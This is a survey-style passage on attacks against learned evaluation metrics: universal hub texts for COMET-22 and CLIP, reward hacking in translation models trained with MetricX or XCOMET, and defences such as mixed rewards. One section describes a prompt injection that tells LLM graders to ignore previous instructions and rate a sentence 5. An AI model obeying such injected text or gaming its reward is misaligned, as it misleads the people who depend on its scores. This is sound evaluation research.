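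The team tested the method on the WMT 2024 systems in 11 language pairs, using every comparison that involved the COMET-selected Tower system. They measured soft pairwise accuracy, the average over pairs of systems of

1 − |p_h − p_m|

Here p_h is the p-value from a test of whether humans prefer one system to the other, and p_m is the p-value from the same test on the metric's scores. A metric scores well if it ranks the two systems in the same order as the raters, with a similar p-value. For example, if p_h is 0.02 and p_m is 0.60, the pair contributes 0.42. The second column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

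| Score | All comparisons | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, the optimised metric | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

In the rows above MintAdjust, COMET ranked Tower at least as accurately as any of the four held-out metrics did, even though COMET had chosen Tower's translations. chrF was by far the worst, presumably because it penalised Tower for wording that differed from the reference. So although chrF did well across all WMT systems, it is not a neutral check on a system that used MBR decoding with a learned metric.

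MintAdjust improved on plain COMET by only 0.0001 across all comparisons and 0.0071 on strong systems. The gain on strong systems could easily be due to chance, because it comes from only 32 comparisons, and a change of 0.23 in one of them would produce a gain of about that size.

Some variants did better. Accuracy over all comparisons rose to 0.8656 with only reference-based metrics as inputs and the other WMT systems as training data. But this was the best of 18 such combinations, all scored on the same test set, so the gain may not carry over to new systems. A plain average of the rescaled reference-based scores reached 0.8457 without training.

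The model of shared errors suggests why this kind of correction has limits. With H as the only input, the regression predicts that O rises by two-thirds of any rise in H. If selection raises O by 3 and H by 2, the correction reduces the rise in O from 3 to 1.33. A rival with the same true improvement but no selection has a rise in H of only 1 and a predicted rise in O of 0.67, so the selected system still appears to have improved twice as much. With one input, the correction only rescales H, and with several it can remove only the errors that the inputs do not share. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that interference also distorts the inputs, and hope that a large and varied set of metrics will dilute the distortion.

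## One text that scores well against any source, 2025 to 2026

The German hotel review that BLEURT scored so highly was a by-product of training a translation model. In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) deliberately set out to build such a universal text for COMET-22. The work began as an entry in a Japanese contest to fool automatic metrics, where it won the prize for the best hack. The method is based on hubness, the tendency of some points in a high-dimensional space to lie near very many others.

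### Points that lie near everything

Embedding models turn each text or image into a vector, and similar items should get nearby vectors. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how many other points in a dataset have a given point x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of this count, N_k(x), is always k, but a few points, the hubs, can have far higher counts. The skewness of the counts measures how lopsided they are:

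S = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N_k. For 10,000 normally distributed random points and k = 5, the skewness was 0.118 in 3 dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100. Across 50 real datasets, the rank correlation between skewness and the number of dimensions was 0.62.

Points near the mean of the data are the likeliest hubs, as *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (2023) notes. A short formula helps explain why. If m is the mean of the data and V is the average squared distance of the points from m, then for any point x

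average of |x − y|² over all points y = |x − m|² + V

A central point is closer to the other points on average, in any number of dimensions. In three dimensions this matters little, because most points have a few neighbours that are much closer than the rest. In hundreds of dimensions all distances become nearly equal, so being slightly closer on average can make a central point a near neighbour of many others.

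Recent image models still have hubs. Even in the least affected case that *GICDM* (2026) measured, the top 1% of points appeared in five-nearest-neighbour lists more than four times as often as the average point, and 10% of points never appeared in any.

A hub is a vector that is the nearest neighbour of unusually many others. It would score well against almost any reference if a metric measured only the distance between output and reference. COMET-22 scores the vectors with a small network, so the term "hub" applies to it only loosely. Deguchi and colleagues look for a vector that this network scores highly on average, and do not test whether it is also an unusually common nearest neighbour.

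### From a vector to a text

Because COMET-22 encodes the output separately, Deguchi and colleagues could look for a good vector first and for a matching text afterwards. For English–Japanese, the search had three steps:

1. Start from the average vector of the reference translations and adjust it by gradient descent to maximise the average COMET-22 score over 2,074 sources and references from WMT 2023. All of COMET's own weights stay fixed.
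2. Convert the vector into text with an inversion model, a language model trained on a million Japanese sentences to reconstruct each sentence from its COMET vector. Sample 1,024 texts this way and keep the one with the highest average score.
3. At each position in that text, try every one of the 250,000 tokens in COMET's vocabulary and keep whichever raises the average score most. Repeat until a full pass changes nothing.

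Deguchi and colleagues then scored the resulting text on 997 WMT 2024 segments that they had not used in the search. For comparison, they translated each source with M2M100, a small model with 418 million parameters. The COMET-22 scores here are multiplied by 100.

| Output | COMET-22, English–Japanese | chrF, English–Japanese | COMET-22, English–German | chrF, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
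| M2M100 translations | 71.4 | 21.4 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| Vector only (step 1) | 91.1 | – | 97.1 | – |
| Text from the inversion model (step 2) | 61.3 | 4.2 | 46.6 | 16.3 |
| Text after token swaps (step 3) | 79.1 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 12.6 |

The vector scores far higher than either text, but there may be no text with that vector. The inversion model only produces a text whose vector is close to it, which lowers the score, and the token swaps then recover part of that loss.

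The final Japanese text's scores also vary less than those of the real translations. Their standard deviation across segments was 6.9, compared with 15.4 for M2M100, and the lowest was 42.5, compared with 14.7. The text's higher average therefore comes partly from never scoring as low as M2M100's failed translations.

The token swaps for English–Japanese took 6,160 seconds on eight graphics cards, or 44 seconds for each of 140 replacements. That is about 14 hours on one card, enough for Jon and Bojar's genetic search to process about 17 sentences. The universal text can be reused on new sources without another search.

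### How far the text gets

The version that beats M2M100 is clearly not a translation. It opens with the Czech word for "business" and mixes Japanese with Chinese, Burmese and Thai, although one stretch is readable Japanese for "whether to provide a strong message every time". It scores 91.7 against the source "But the new ones cover that area just fine". This is its highest score on the test set, so its usual score is lower.

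The version from the inversion model is fluent but odd. It says roughly that "Zabaraa" had been wondering what features it had, and that this was not contrary to expectations. It scores 10 points below M2M100, and its German counterpart scores 19 points below. On the WMT 2023 English–German set, the fluent German text averaged 46.9, much closer to the 37.3 for the unrelated sentences that Zouhar and colleagues tested than to the 83.7 for real translations.

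M2M100 is also easy to beat. Deguchi and colleagues placed the final text on the WMT 2023 English–Japanese leaderboard, where it ranks eleventh of 17 with 83.1, ahead of ANVITA (82.7) and five other systems. The best system scored 88.2 and GPT-4 scored 87.0. A score of 83.1 for nonsense is still alarming, but the search had used this test set and its references, which competing systems would not have had. That advantage may be modest, because the text scored 4.0 points lower on the unseen 2024 set, while M2M100, which had not been tuned on either set, dropped by 7.2. The 2024 texts may simply be harder.

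Deguchi and colleagues also tried the Japanese text, unchanged, on other language pairs from WMT 2023.

| Language pair | Text found for English–Japanese | M2M100 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese–English | 63.4 | 69.1 |
| English–German | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| German–English | 60.7 | 75.6 |

They describe this as generalising across languages, but the text scores below M2M100 in all three pairs. Its scores are still far too high for gibberish. For English–German, it beats the fluent German text by 15 points, even though the search for the German text used German references.

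### Is the text too easy to detect?

A developer who checks a lexical metric should catch a text with a chrF score of 2.7. In the talk slides *260624_NLP-colloquium* (Deguchi, 2026), Deguchi recalls that reviewers raised this objection before the paper was accepted and that he found it fairly damaging.

The paper replies that a filter seems obvious only once someone has shown that hub texts exist. It adds that people already use COMET scores without such checks, and that the inversion model produces fluent text, which is much harder to detect automatically.

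The point about fluency is the weakest, because the fluent text does not outscore even M2M100, and the text that does outscore it is easy to filter out. The repeated captions of 2020 and the hotel reviews of 2023 had also already given developers reason to count identical outputs, a check that catches any single universal text, however fluent.

The argument about practical use is stronger, but its examples don't quite fit. Deguchi and colleagues cite WMT 2024's use of COMET to decide which systems human raters would see, but that selection used MetricX and COMETKiwi. Their other example is filtering training data, which is usually done with reference-free metrics. They did not test the text on any of these metrics. The danger is clearest for someone who ranks systems by COMET-22 alone and never reads their output.

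An attacker could avoid the repetition check by running the token swaps from many starting texts. The paper does not include this experiment. The resulting texts would probably still score poorly on a lexical metric, since the search does not reward matching the reference's wording.

### Captions, where there are no shared words to count

The objection about wording led the same group to image captions, because an image has no words to compare with a caption. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, attacked CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into one vector space. CLIPScore rates a caption by the cosine of the angle between its vector t and the image's vector i:

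CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(t, i), 0)

It needs no reference caption. Like BERTScore, it is not trained on human ratings, but it has the same kind of weakness as COMET. The best vector is also easier to find than for COMET. For a set of images, the average cosine with a vector v is

(v / |v|) · m

where m is the average of the image vectors after each has been scaled to length 1. This product is largest when v points in the same direction as m. The best vector is therefore just the average image, which fits the earlier explanation that hubs lie near the centre of the data.

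Deguchi and colleagues again used an inversion model and token swaps, but kept the best 5, 10 or 20 versions of the text at each stage instead of one. They tuned a separate text for each of ten CLIP-type models on images from MSCOCO, a standard caption dataset. They then tested the texts on other MSCOCO images and on nocaps, which has different kinds of images. The results for four of the models illustrate the range.

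| Model | MSCOCO, human captions | MSCOCO, hub text | Hub text wins | nocaps, human captions | nocaps, hub text | Hub text wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, base size | 0.759 | 0.842 | 78.6% | 0.758 | 0.814 | 71.1% |
| LAION, ViT-H | 0.771 | 0.825 | 65.9% | 0.759 | 0.716 | 35.4% |
| Apple, DFN5B-378 | 0.837 | 1.023 | 90.0% | 0.841 | 0.814 | 41.1% |
| AltCLIP | 0.635 | 0.643 | 52.1% | 0.623 | 0.628 | 51.8% |

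On MSCOCO, the hub text averaged higher than the human captions for all ten models. On nocaps it averaged higher for five, so its success partly depends on images like those used in the search. Even so, this failure is more serious than COMET's, because the hub text outscores captions that people wrote for each image, whereas COMET's outscored the output of a weak translator. The Apple model agrees well with human ratings of captions, yet on MSCOCO it scored the hub text above the human caption for nine images in ten. Google's SigLIP 2, a newer model trained with a different loss, also scored the hub text higher, at 0.406 compared with 0.381 for human captions.

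Part of the cause may be that CLIP's caption vectors form one cluster and its image vectors another. During the token swaps, the hub text's vector moved away from the captions and towards the middle of the images. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) describes a similar effect in the opposite direction in ImageBind, which also represents images and texts in a shared vector space. Images had an average similarity of 0.311 with their own captions, but an image altered to lie near the centre of the text queries averaged 0.392 with all of them. Image-to-image searches were harder to attack. This separation between images and texts may be one reason CLIP did worse than COMET, which compares texts with texts, though the two tests differ in many other ways.

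The CLIP texts are garbled too. The one for OpenAI's base model begins "today color photo" and continues with word fragments and symbols. Deguchi and colleagues accept that a language model could flag such a text as improbable, but warn that this check takes computing time and might reject good captions that contain rare technical terms. In caption scoring, counting repeated outputs would again catch the text. Counting helps less in image search, where a single copy does harm. When Deguchi and colleagues added one copy of the hub text to the MSCOCO captions, the share of searches with a correct top result fell from 50.5% to 44.2% for OpenAI's base model and from 70.4% to 41.1% for Apple's. Adding a random caption instead made no difference for OpenAI's model.

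### Fluent sentences that fool grammar metrics

A universal text does not have to be gibberish when the metric gives little weight to meaning. In *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025) attacked four metrics that score a corrected sentence without comparing it to a human correction. They built a separate attack for each metric and ran it on the 4,384 sentences of the standard BEA-2019 development set. They compared the attacks with ten strong correction systems, three of them ensembles.

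| Metric | Output of the attack | Attack's score | Best real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOME | The same sentence for every input | 1.013 | 0.846 |
| Scribendi | The input with one word replaced | 4,179 | 2,200 |
| IMPARA | A fluent sentence on a similar subject | 0.911 | 0.763 |

SOME is the closest relative of COMET here, since it is trained on human ratings. It adds up separate scores for grammar, fluency and preserved meaning:

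SOME = 0.55 × grammar + 0.43 × fluency + 0.02 × meaning

Goto and colleagues used the metric SOME to score more than a million corrected sentences on grammar and fluency alone, and picked the highest-scoring one, "The weather is mild." As a correction of "You will be interesting in this job?", it gets 1.031 for grammar, 1.012 for fluency and 0.431 for meaning, for a total of 1.011. Raising the meaning score to 1 would add only 0.011 to the total. The sentence is natural English, so a check for unnatural text would not catch it. SOME's ranking of 14 ordinary systems still correlated with the human ranking at more than 0.95.

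Scribendi gives a sentence one point if the correction is more probable than the input under the language model GPT-2 and similar enough to it. Otherwise, it usually subtracts a point. The attack replaces a single word to make the sentence slightly more probable. In the example, changing "You" to "What" was enough, though the grammar is still wrong for the intended question.

IMPARA scores only the quality of the corrected sentence, but returns zero unless that sentence's vector is close enough to the input's. Goto and colleagues searched 3.6 million sentences for the 256 nearest to each input and chose the one with the highest score. For the same example, they got "I hope it will be a suitable job for me." Its similarity to the input is 0.902, just above the threshold of 0.9.

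### Were language models fooled?

In the fourth metric, a large language model rates up to five corrections at once, each from 1 to 5. The attack replaces every correction with an instruction to ignore the previous instructions and give the sentence a 5. Goto and colleagues tested two versions of the prompt on 400 sentences, one showing whole sentences and the other showing lists of edits. They turned the ratings into a ranking with TrueSkill, which infers each system's strength from pairwise comparisons and gives better systems higher values.

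| Language model | Attack, sentences | Best real system, sentences | Attack, edits | Best real system, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.230 | 0.097 | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.278 | 0.075 | 0.163 | 0.022 |

The attack beat every real system in five of the six tests. When Goto and colleagues repeated the tests against 14 other correction systems, it beat all of them in only four of the six, once by just 0.001, and failed with GPT-4o-mini on both prompts. Most of the 25 open models they also tried were vulnerable, though some larger ones resisted the attack in certain tests.

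This weakness differs from COMET's because the language model follows an instruction hidden in the text it should be rating, with no search for high-scoring words. Translation metrics can have a milder form of this problem. In the contest where the COMET attack began, Morioka, Sugiyama and colleagues (2025, *NLP2025SharedTask翻訳部門*) found that the prompted metric GEMBA rated a translation higher when they added a note calling it a professional's work. All the models that Goto and colleagues tested are now old, so their results don't show whether current models would follow the same instruction.

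Goto and colleagues suggest averaging each system's rank over several metrics, and report that this effectively lowers the attacks' ranks. But in their published results for SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA combined, the IMPARA attack still ranked fifth of 14, ahead of six real systems. It had also beaten every real system on SOME alone, a metric it was not designed to fool. In a larger ensemble of nine scores, the instruction to give a 5 ranked sixth, ahead of five real systems. Six of those nine scores came from prompted language models, so most of the ensemble was vulnerable to this attack.

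## Learned metrics as training rewards, 2023 to 2026

A translation model trained on a metric's score can exploit the metric by changing how it translates each sentence, which is harder to spot than a universal text that is the same for every input. Such training can go badly wrong. In 2023, minimum risk training with BLEURT as the reward led a model to write hotel reviews instead of translations. Developers have since turned to preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, mostly for large language models that already translate well.

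### Two training objectives

In preference optimisation, the metric does its work before training starts. It scores several translations of each source x, and the developer keeps the best as the chosen translation y_c and the worst as the rejected one, y_r. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a version for translation, known as CPO, which minimises the average over all pairs of

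L = −log σ(β · log [π(y_c | x) / π(y_r | x)]) − log π(y_c | x)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a translation, σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is a constant. The first term falls as the chosen translation becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. On its own, it could fall even if both became less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability fell more. The second term, ordinary likelihood training on the chosen translation, counteracts this.

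In reinforcement learning, the metric scores new translations throughout training. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of translations of the same source, gives each a reward r_k, and maximises the group's average of

min(ρ_k · A_k, clip(ρ_k, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_k) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A_k is the translation's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. ρ_k is the translation's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Clipping this ratio limits how much one update can change the model, and the KL term penalises distance from the starting model, π_ref.

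If four translations have rewards of −2, −3, −3 and −4, their advantages (A) are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of −2.9, −3.0, −3.0 and −3.1 give the same advantages. GRPO therefore updates the model just as strongly when the scores hardly differ, and a slight bias in the metric can then determine the direction of the update.

### How training goes beyond selection

When a metric is used only to choose among N samples from a model, the chance of choosing a given text is at most N times the model's probability of producing it. With 1,024 samples, a text with a one-in-a-million probability is chosen at most about once in a thousand attempts, however high its score. Repeated training updates have no such limit, since doubling a one-in-a-million probability twenty times brings it close to 1. The model must still sample a text before the metric can reward it, so training probably mostly amplifies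 faults that the model already produces occasionally.

*Mending the Holes* allows a rough comparison of the two. The researchers started from LLaMAX3, an open multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, and built a reward from MetricX-24 and two safeguards described below. They fine-tuned one version on the highest-reward translation out of 32 samples for each source, and trained another using GRPO with the same reward. Across many language pairs, fine-tuning raised BLEU from 17.3 to 18.8 and XCOMET from 65.0 to 67.3, while GRPO raised them to 19.5 and 71.3. Fine-tuning achieved about 70% of GRPO's gain in BLEU but only about 36% of its gain in XCOMET, so GRPO's additional gain was mainly on the learned metric.

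### Preference pairs ranked by XCOMET

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, tested CPO on ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. Their data contained over 20,000 sentence pairs between English and five other languages. Each source sentence had three candidate translations: ALMA's own, GPT-4's and the human reference. The reference-free version of XCOMET picked the best and the worst of the three. For comparison, the team fine-tuned ALMA on only the translations XCOMET ranked best. These are the results for translation out of English on the WMT 2022 test set.

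| Training | XCOMET (optimised) | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.91 | 81.17 | 1.83 | 49.49 | 28.28 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen translations | 92.38 | 81.67 | 1.77 | 50.28 | 28.91 |
| CPO, all three candidates | 92.75 | 83.60 | 1.64 | 47.69 | 25.63 |
| CPO, no human references | 92.44 | 81.97 | 1.78 | 50.67 | 28.55 |
| CPO, ALMA's own samples, tuned pairs | 92.87 | 83.47 | 1.66 | 49.11 | 27.57 |

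With all three candidates, CPO improved every learned metric and lowered both lexical metrics, a pattern also seen in MBR decoding. In translation into English, however, chrF rose along with XCOMET, which increased from 87.80 to 89.95.

The fall in chrF is doubtful evidence that the model exploited XCOMET, because CPO lowered chrF even further, to 42.50, when the team ranked the pairs with chrF instead. chrF always scores the reference above the other candidates, so every pair trained the model to imitate the human translator and avoid a machine's wording. Leaving out the references raised chrF to 51.11. When the team always made the reference the chosen translation, XCOMET fell to 86.97, even though the reference had the higher XCOMET score in every pair. CPO can evidently damage translations regardless of the metric's faults, at least when the chosen and rejected texts come from very different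 sources.

The team preferred to fix this by taking both the chosen and the rejected text from ALMA. They sampled 50 translations of each source and found that the best pairs had a chosen text about 5% above ALMA's usual XCOMET score and a rejected text about 10% below it. This almost removed the loss in chrF on the 2022 texts, but removed less of it on the 2023 texts. There, chrF was 47.31 before training, 44.29 after training with the three mixed candidates, and 46.48 after training with ALMA's texts alone. These results all come from automatic metrics, so it is unclear which of these models people would prefer.

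### From 8% to 92% in the wrong language

Reinforcement learning has produced more obvious failures. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that training on a reference-free metric could raise the reward while the translations got worse. They attribute this to the metric scoring some incorrect translations highly, which training then makes more common.

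*Mending the Holes* measured such a failure on LLaMAX3. The training data was news text in 22 languages without translations, so the reward had to be reference-free. The table gives results for MetricX-24 alone and after the researchers added each safeguard. The BLEU and XCOMET figures are averages over translation into and out of seven languages. Output in the wrong language gets the minimum XCOMET score.

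| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65 | 19.5 | 71.3 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 | – | – |

The starting model used the wrong language in about one output in 13. If such errors were spread evenly, about 47% of groups of eight translations would contain at least one. MetricX doesn't penalise the error, so training could often reinforce it. Wrong-language output may also explain the drop to 40 tokens, because the same content takes fewer tokens in some languages than in others.

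The published examples show other exploits. In one, an English sentence about safety in gymnastics was to be translated into Chinese. MetricX, which predicts error points on a 25-point scale where lower is better, gave a Korean translation only 2.36 and an English paraphrase 3.08. The best score among the faulty texts was 2.05, for a Chinese translation that added a clause about athletes concentrating on training without worrying about safety.

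Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to exploit MetricX-24 by writing its translation twice in every output. MetricX-24 can work with or without a reference and reads all its inputs as one sequence. The researchers explain that it treated the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matched perfectly. The much larger 8-billion-parameter models never did this.

Jinnai (2026), in *CAT-Translate*, reports that MetricX-24 also barely penalizes unwanted formatting, such as asterisks and headings, or explanations added to a translation. *RIVAL* describes a reward model that gave high scores to subtitle translations with invented content. That reward model had learned to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of the model in training, so the problem is not limited to metrics like COMET that are trained to predict human ratings.

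### Rules, mixed rewards and retraining

The language check in *Mending the Holes* sets the reward to −25, the worst possible MetricX score, if a language identification program detects the wrong language. This solved the main problem, but BLEU was still well below its starting value, while XCOMET was above its own. *Mending the Holes* attributes this difference to over-translation.

They therefore added a word alignment score. A multilingual model gives each word a vector, and a program pairs words of the source and the translation that have similar vectors. P is the number of pairs divided by the length of the translation, R is the number of pairs divided by the length of the source, and the score is

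F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a source has 10 words and 9 of them have partners in the translation. If the translation also has 10 words, F1 is 0.90. Adding five invented words with no partners would lower precision to 0.60 and F1 to 0.72. The researchers gave F1 a weight of 20, so the invented words would lower the reward by 3.6 points.

The safeguard treats a source word copied into the translation as perfectly aligned, so the reward needed a second program to find and mask passages in another language. Raising the safeguard's weight from 0 to 20 improved BLEU on the validation set from 12.9 to 19.7 but made the MetricX score slightly worse. At 25, the BLEU, MetricX and XCOMET scores were all worse than at 20. The researchers chose the weight by BLEU because they expected training to inflate the learned metrics' scores.

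The run that ended with 92% of its output in the wrong language clipped its updates and had a KL penalty (β = 0.01) for diverging from the starting model, but these did not prevent the collapse. A stronger penalty might have prevented it, though it would also have limited useful changes.

Jinnai trained models for translation between Japanese and English with a mixed reward:

R = MetricX + 0.1 · BLEU − λ₁ · (format difference) − λ₂ · (length difference)

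The reward uses MetricX and BLEU scores normalised within each batch. A translation between 0.8 and 1.2 times the length of the reference has no length penalty, and one shorter than half or longer than twice the reference gets no reward. The format penalty works the same way, but is based on the number of changes needed to turn one text's sequence of formatting characters into the other's.

Jinnai read outputs during training and noticed no exploitation of the reward, but no independent raters checked this. The largest model had the highest average BLEU of the systems compared on five collections of business, legal, medical, financial and patent texts (37.7, against 32.4 for the best competing system), but BLEU was part of the reward. The same model ranked sixth of 22 on M-Prometheus, a language model that rates translations from 1 to 5.

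M-Prometheus is also an unreliable check. Jinnai points out that it gave 5 out of 5 to a competing system's medical translation that had a long explanatory note attached. That translation also names the wrong drug, dexamethasone instead of fludrocortisone.

*RIVAL* tests whether retraining the reward model on the translator's latest output helps. In its experiments on Chinese–English subtitles, the first reward model could tell strong translations from weak ones with 99.5% accuracy, but only for the kind of output it was trained on. As the translator changed, the reward kept rising, but the gap between its translations and GPT-4o's, measured by GPT-4o's average rating over four qualities, narrowed and then widened again. *RIVAL* therefore alternates between training the reward model and training the translator.

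| Model | GPT-4o rating | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o translations | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| First reward model | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| Reward model retrained once | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| Reward model retrained twice | 3.53 | 66.49 |

The first retraining raised both the COMETKiwi score and GPT-4o's rating. After the second, the COMETKiwi score rose slightly again, but GPT-4o's rating fell, with the largest drops in coherence and accuracy. GPT-4o also wrote the translations used as the standard of good quality, so its ratings may favour output that resembles its own.

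For news translation, *RIVAL* also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. After two retrainings, English–Chinese BLEU was 39.4 with this addition and 30.1 without it, and COMETKiwi was also slightly higher (72.6 against 71.9).

Stopping early would also have helped in *RIVAL*'s first run, since the ratings improved before they declined. But as with BLEURT in 2023, the reward did not show when the decline began. Jinnai found weaknesses in every checkpoint of the smallest model and, instead of choosing one, averaged the weights of the last three. The averaged model scored lower on WMT texts but did better on hand-written adversarial examples.

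### Gains that human raters confirmed

The strongest evidence for training on learned metrics comes from *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), by Google's translation research team. It describes models built from Gemma 3 by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The reward combines two metrics, reference-free MetricX-24 and chrF, with a language model that marks MQM errors, a rater of natural wording and a general-purpose reward model. The error marker and the naturalness rater judge particular words, so training can penalise the faulty part of a translation instead of the whole.

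Professional translators compared the results with the original Gemma 3's output on WMT's 2025 texts, and the same rater judged all versions of a document. The scores are MQM error totals, so lower is better.

| Language pair | Gemma 3, 27B | TranslateGemma, 27B | TranslateGemma, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
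| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |

The 27-billion-parameter model improved in seven of the ten language pairs, stayed about the same in the two pairs into German and got worse in Japanese–English. Its average error total across the ten pairs fell from 6.4 to 5.9. This improvement over a strong starting model counters the objection that such training merely inflates scores.

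The ratings compare only the original model with the finished one, so they don't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed. A metric also helped select the fine-tuning data. The team sampled 128 Gemini translations of each source and used MetricX to choose among them.

Raters also preferred translations from the fully safeguarded model in *Mending the Holes* to those from LLaMAX3, by 42% to 24% in Azerbaijani–Portuguese and 51% to 10% in English–Kannada. He, Wang and colleagues also report that human preference studies confirmed their gains after they had dealt with the exploits. According to *Mending the Holes*, they did this by adding rules that penalise the exploits.

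Rule-based checks and mixed rewards therefore have some support from human evaluation, but only as parts of complete systems. No human evaluation compared LLaMAX3 trained with and without word alignment, or TranslateGemma trained with and without chrF. The evidence for choosing preference pairs from the model's own output, retraining the reward model, and stopping early comes from automatic scores.

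Another argument for these rewards is that the alternatives may be no better. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested CometKiwi on a benchmark for picking which of two translations people had rated higher. With only 550 million parameters, CometKiwi did about as well as much larger language models on German and better on Chinese. But picking the better of two translations is a much easier test than remaining reliable over thousands of training updates.

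### The case against

The 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma model scored better than the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on MetricX (3.60 against 4.04, lower is better) and on COMET-22 (83.5 against 83.1), which was not part of the training reward. Human raters, however, found the smaller model worse in seven of the ten language pairs and better in only two. The comparison is not exact, because the metric scores came from different texts and a wider set of languages. Even among the seven pairs translated from English, the smaller model did worse in four. A developer who relied on MetricX and COMET-22 to choose between the two models would probably have chosen the worse one.

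Google's team traced the failure in Japanese–English to mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less common. Amrhein and Sennrich had found a weakness with names in COMET in 2022. The two findings may be linked, but MetricX is a different metric, and fine-tuning could have caused the errors with names.

The gains also seem to depend on how good the model already is. Raters saw large improvements in Marathi, Serbian and Kannada but none in German, although the MetricX score for English–German had improved by 27%. This resembles earlier results with selection, where learned metrics helped weak models more than strong ones.

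How well COMET works as a reward also depends on the type of text. *R1-T1* (2025) trains a reasoning model with reference-based COMET as the reward, and warns that such continuous scores may make training unstable. *DeepTrans* (2025) argues that COMET is poorly calibrated as a training objective and works badly as a metric for literature. COMET may therefore be a poor reward for literary translation even before a model learns to exploit it.

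### Metrics designed to resist manipulation

Instead of patching an existing metric, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, ask what kind of score would leave nothing to gain from manipulation. Their answer is mutual information, which measures how much a text X reveals about an independently written reference Y. Changing X without access to Y can't add information about Y. For any such change σ,

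I(σ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Padding a summary with empty sentences or exaggerating its claims therefore can't raise the true value. A real metric has to estimate that value, however. If its average score S is never more than ε away from the truth, then

average of S(σ(X), Y) ≤ average of S(X, Y) + 2ε

One ε allows for overrating the manipulated text and the other for underrating the original.

One such metric uses a language model to judge whether a text and its reference describe the same item, repeats this with a reference from an unrelated task, and subtracts the second result from the first. The version that Xu and colleagues found most robust first breaks the references into single statements. Suppose a summary supports 6 of 10 statements in its own reference and 1 of 10 in an unrelated one, for a score of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If generic filler leads the language model to count one more statement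 from each reference as supported, the score stays at 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

Xu and colleagues tested metrics on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Deleting every other sentence should lower the score, and adding filler or making claims more extreme should not raise it. Language models that directly rated the texts agreed best with human ratings but could be manipulated. Metrics based on mutual information were much harder to manipulate. A metric passed if its score showed no statistically significant rise, a lenient standard for the smallest dataset, which had only 50 summaries. The manipulations were fixed in advance, so these tests are closer to the 2020 to 2022 tests with hand-made texts than to a training run.

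As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee requires ε to be small for every manipulated text. It is weakest on unfamiliar text, where it matters most, because learned metrics go wrong there and training keeps producing more such text.

The tests did not include translation, which raises a further difficulty. A Korean translation contains nearly the same information as a Chinese one, and an untranslated copy of the source contains all of it. Adding an invented clause to a translation leaves the rest of its information intact. A perfect measure of mutual information need not penalise any of these errors, although it wouldn't reward them either. A translation model trained on such a score would need a separate language check and some penalty for added text.
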